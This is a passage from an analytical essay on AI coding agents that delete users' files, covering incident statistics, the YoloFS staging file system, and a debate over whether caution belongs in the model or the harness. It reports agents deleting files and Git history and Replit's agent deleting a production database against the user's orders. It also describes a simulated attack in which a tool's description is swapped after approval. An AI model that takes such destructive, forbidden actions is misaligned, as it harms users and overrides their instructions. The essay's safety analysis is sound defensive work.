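The ability to undo an agent's actions is useful when both the model and the user miss the danger. Among the incidents in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* where the outcome was known, 31% were easy to reverse, 29% took substantial effort and 40% involved permanent loss. Programmers often rely on Git, a tool that records versions of a project's files. Git doesn't cover files outside the project, files that nobody has added to it, such as a folder of family photographs, or files that the user has told it to ignore, and an agent can delete the history itself.

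The same researchers built YoloFS, a Linux file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. It also shows the agent what each command did. Claude noticed and reversed the damage in eight of the 11 jobs with hidden side effects. In the other three, it mistook the changes for a normal part of the job, but the user could still reject them.

Disk cleaning is an awkward case for this method because deleted files keep taking up space until the user makes the deletion final. The user still has to decide about the photographs, but can do so later, with a list of the affected files. A separate backup that the agent can't reach avoids the space problem, though it can't undo a sent email or a payment. Someone clearing out the backup drive itself should be particularly careful, since the agent may be working on the only backup.

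### Whether caution belongs in the model or the harness

Some people conclude that caution belongs in the harness, or in the file system beneath it, and that the choice of model matters little. Pochampally's tests showed that even stock open-weight models often don't ask first. In ROGUE-AI, differences between incidents explained 75% of the variation in harm, while differences between models explained only 2%. Checks outside the model worked even when the model couldn't have seen the danger. In one simulation, someone changed a tool's description after the user had approved it. Harm occurred in 15 of 16 sessions when the harness checked only the tool's name, and in none of 16 when it also checked that the description hadn't changed.

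The opposing argument is that many people switch approvals off, which leaves the model's own pause as the last check before a deletion. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with approvals bypassed. In 80 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the user had approved everything in advance. These figures come mostly from users of commercial coding agents. People who run uncensored models at home may switch approvals off more often, since they have already shown that they dislike interruptions, but nobody seems to have measured how often they do.

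One ROGUE-AI simulation suggests that a model's own hesitation can also prevent data loss when approvals are off. It recreates a 2025 incident in which Replit's agent deleted a production database even though the user had forbidden changes. With approvals skipped, the models in Codex and Claude Code both stopped and asked for permission, and no data was lost. Both were unmodified closed models with an explicit rule to follow.

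The 2% figure is weaker evidence for the harness side than it looks. In 51 of the 108 simulations none of the five models caused harm, and in 18 all five did, so most of the simulations couldn't reveal a difference between the models. All five were stock models, so the figure doesn't include any effect of removing refusals. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, by contrast, some stock models never acted when they could see two matches, and others almost always did.

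The argument for relying on the harness is stronger on reliability, because an edit to the weights can't disable an approval step. But the choice of model still matters, even for people who leave approvals on. A simple harness asks about every deletion, including hundreds of temporary files, and users stop reading. A model that deletes the temporary files and asks only about the photographs gives the user a single important question to read. If an uncensored variant no longer asks that question, the user has to notice "old_phone" among the routine prompts.
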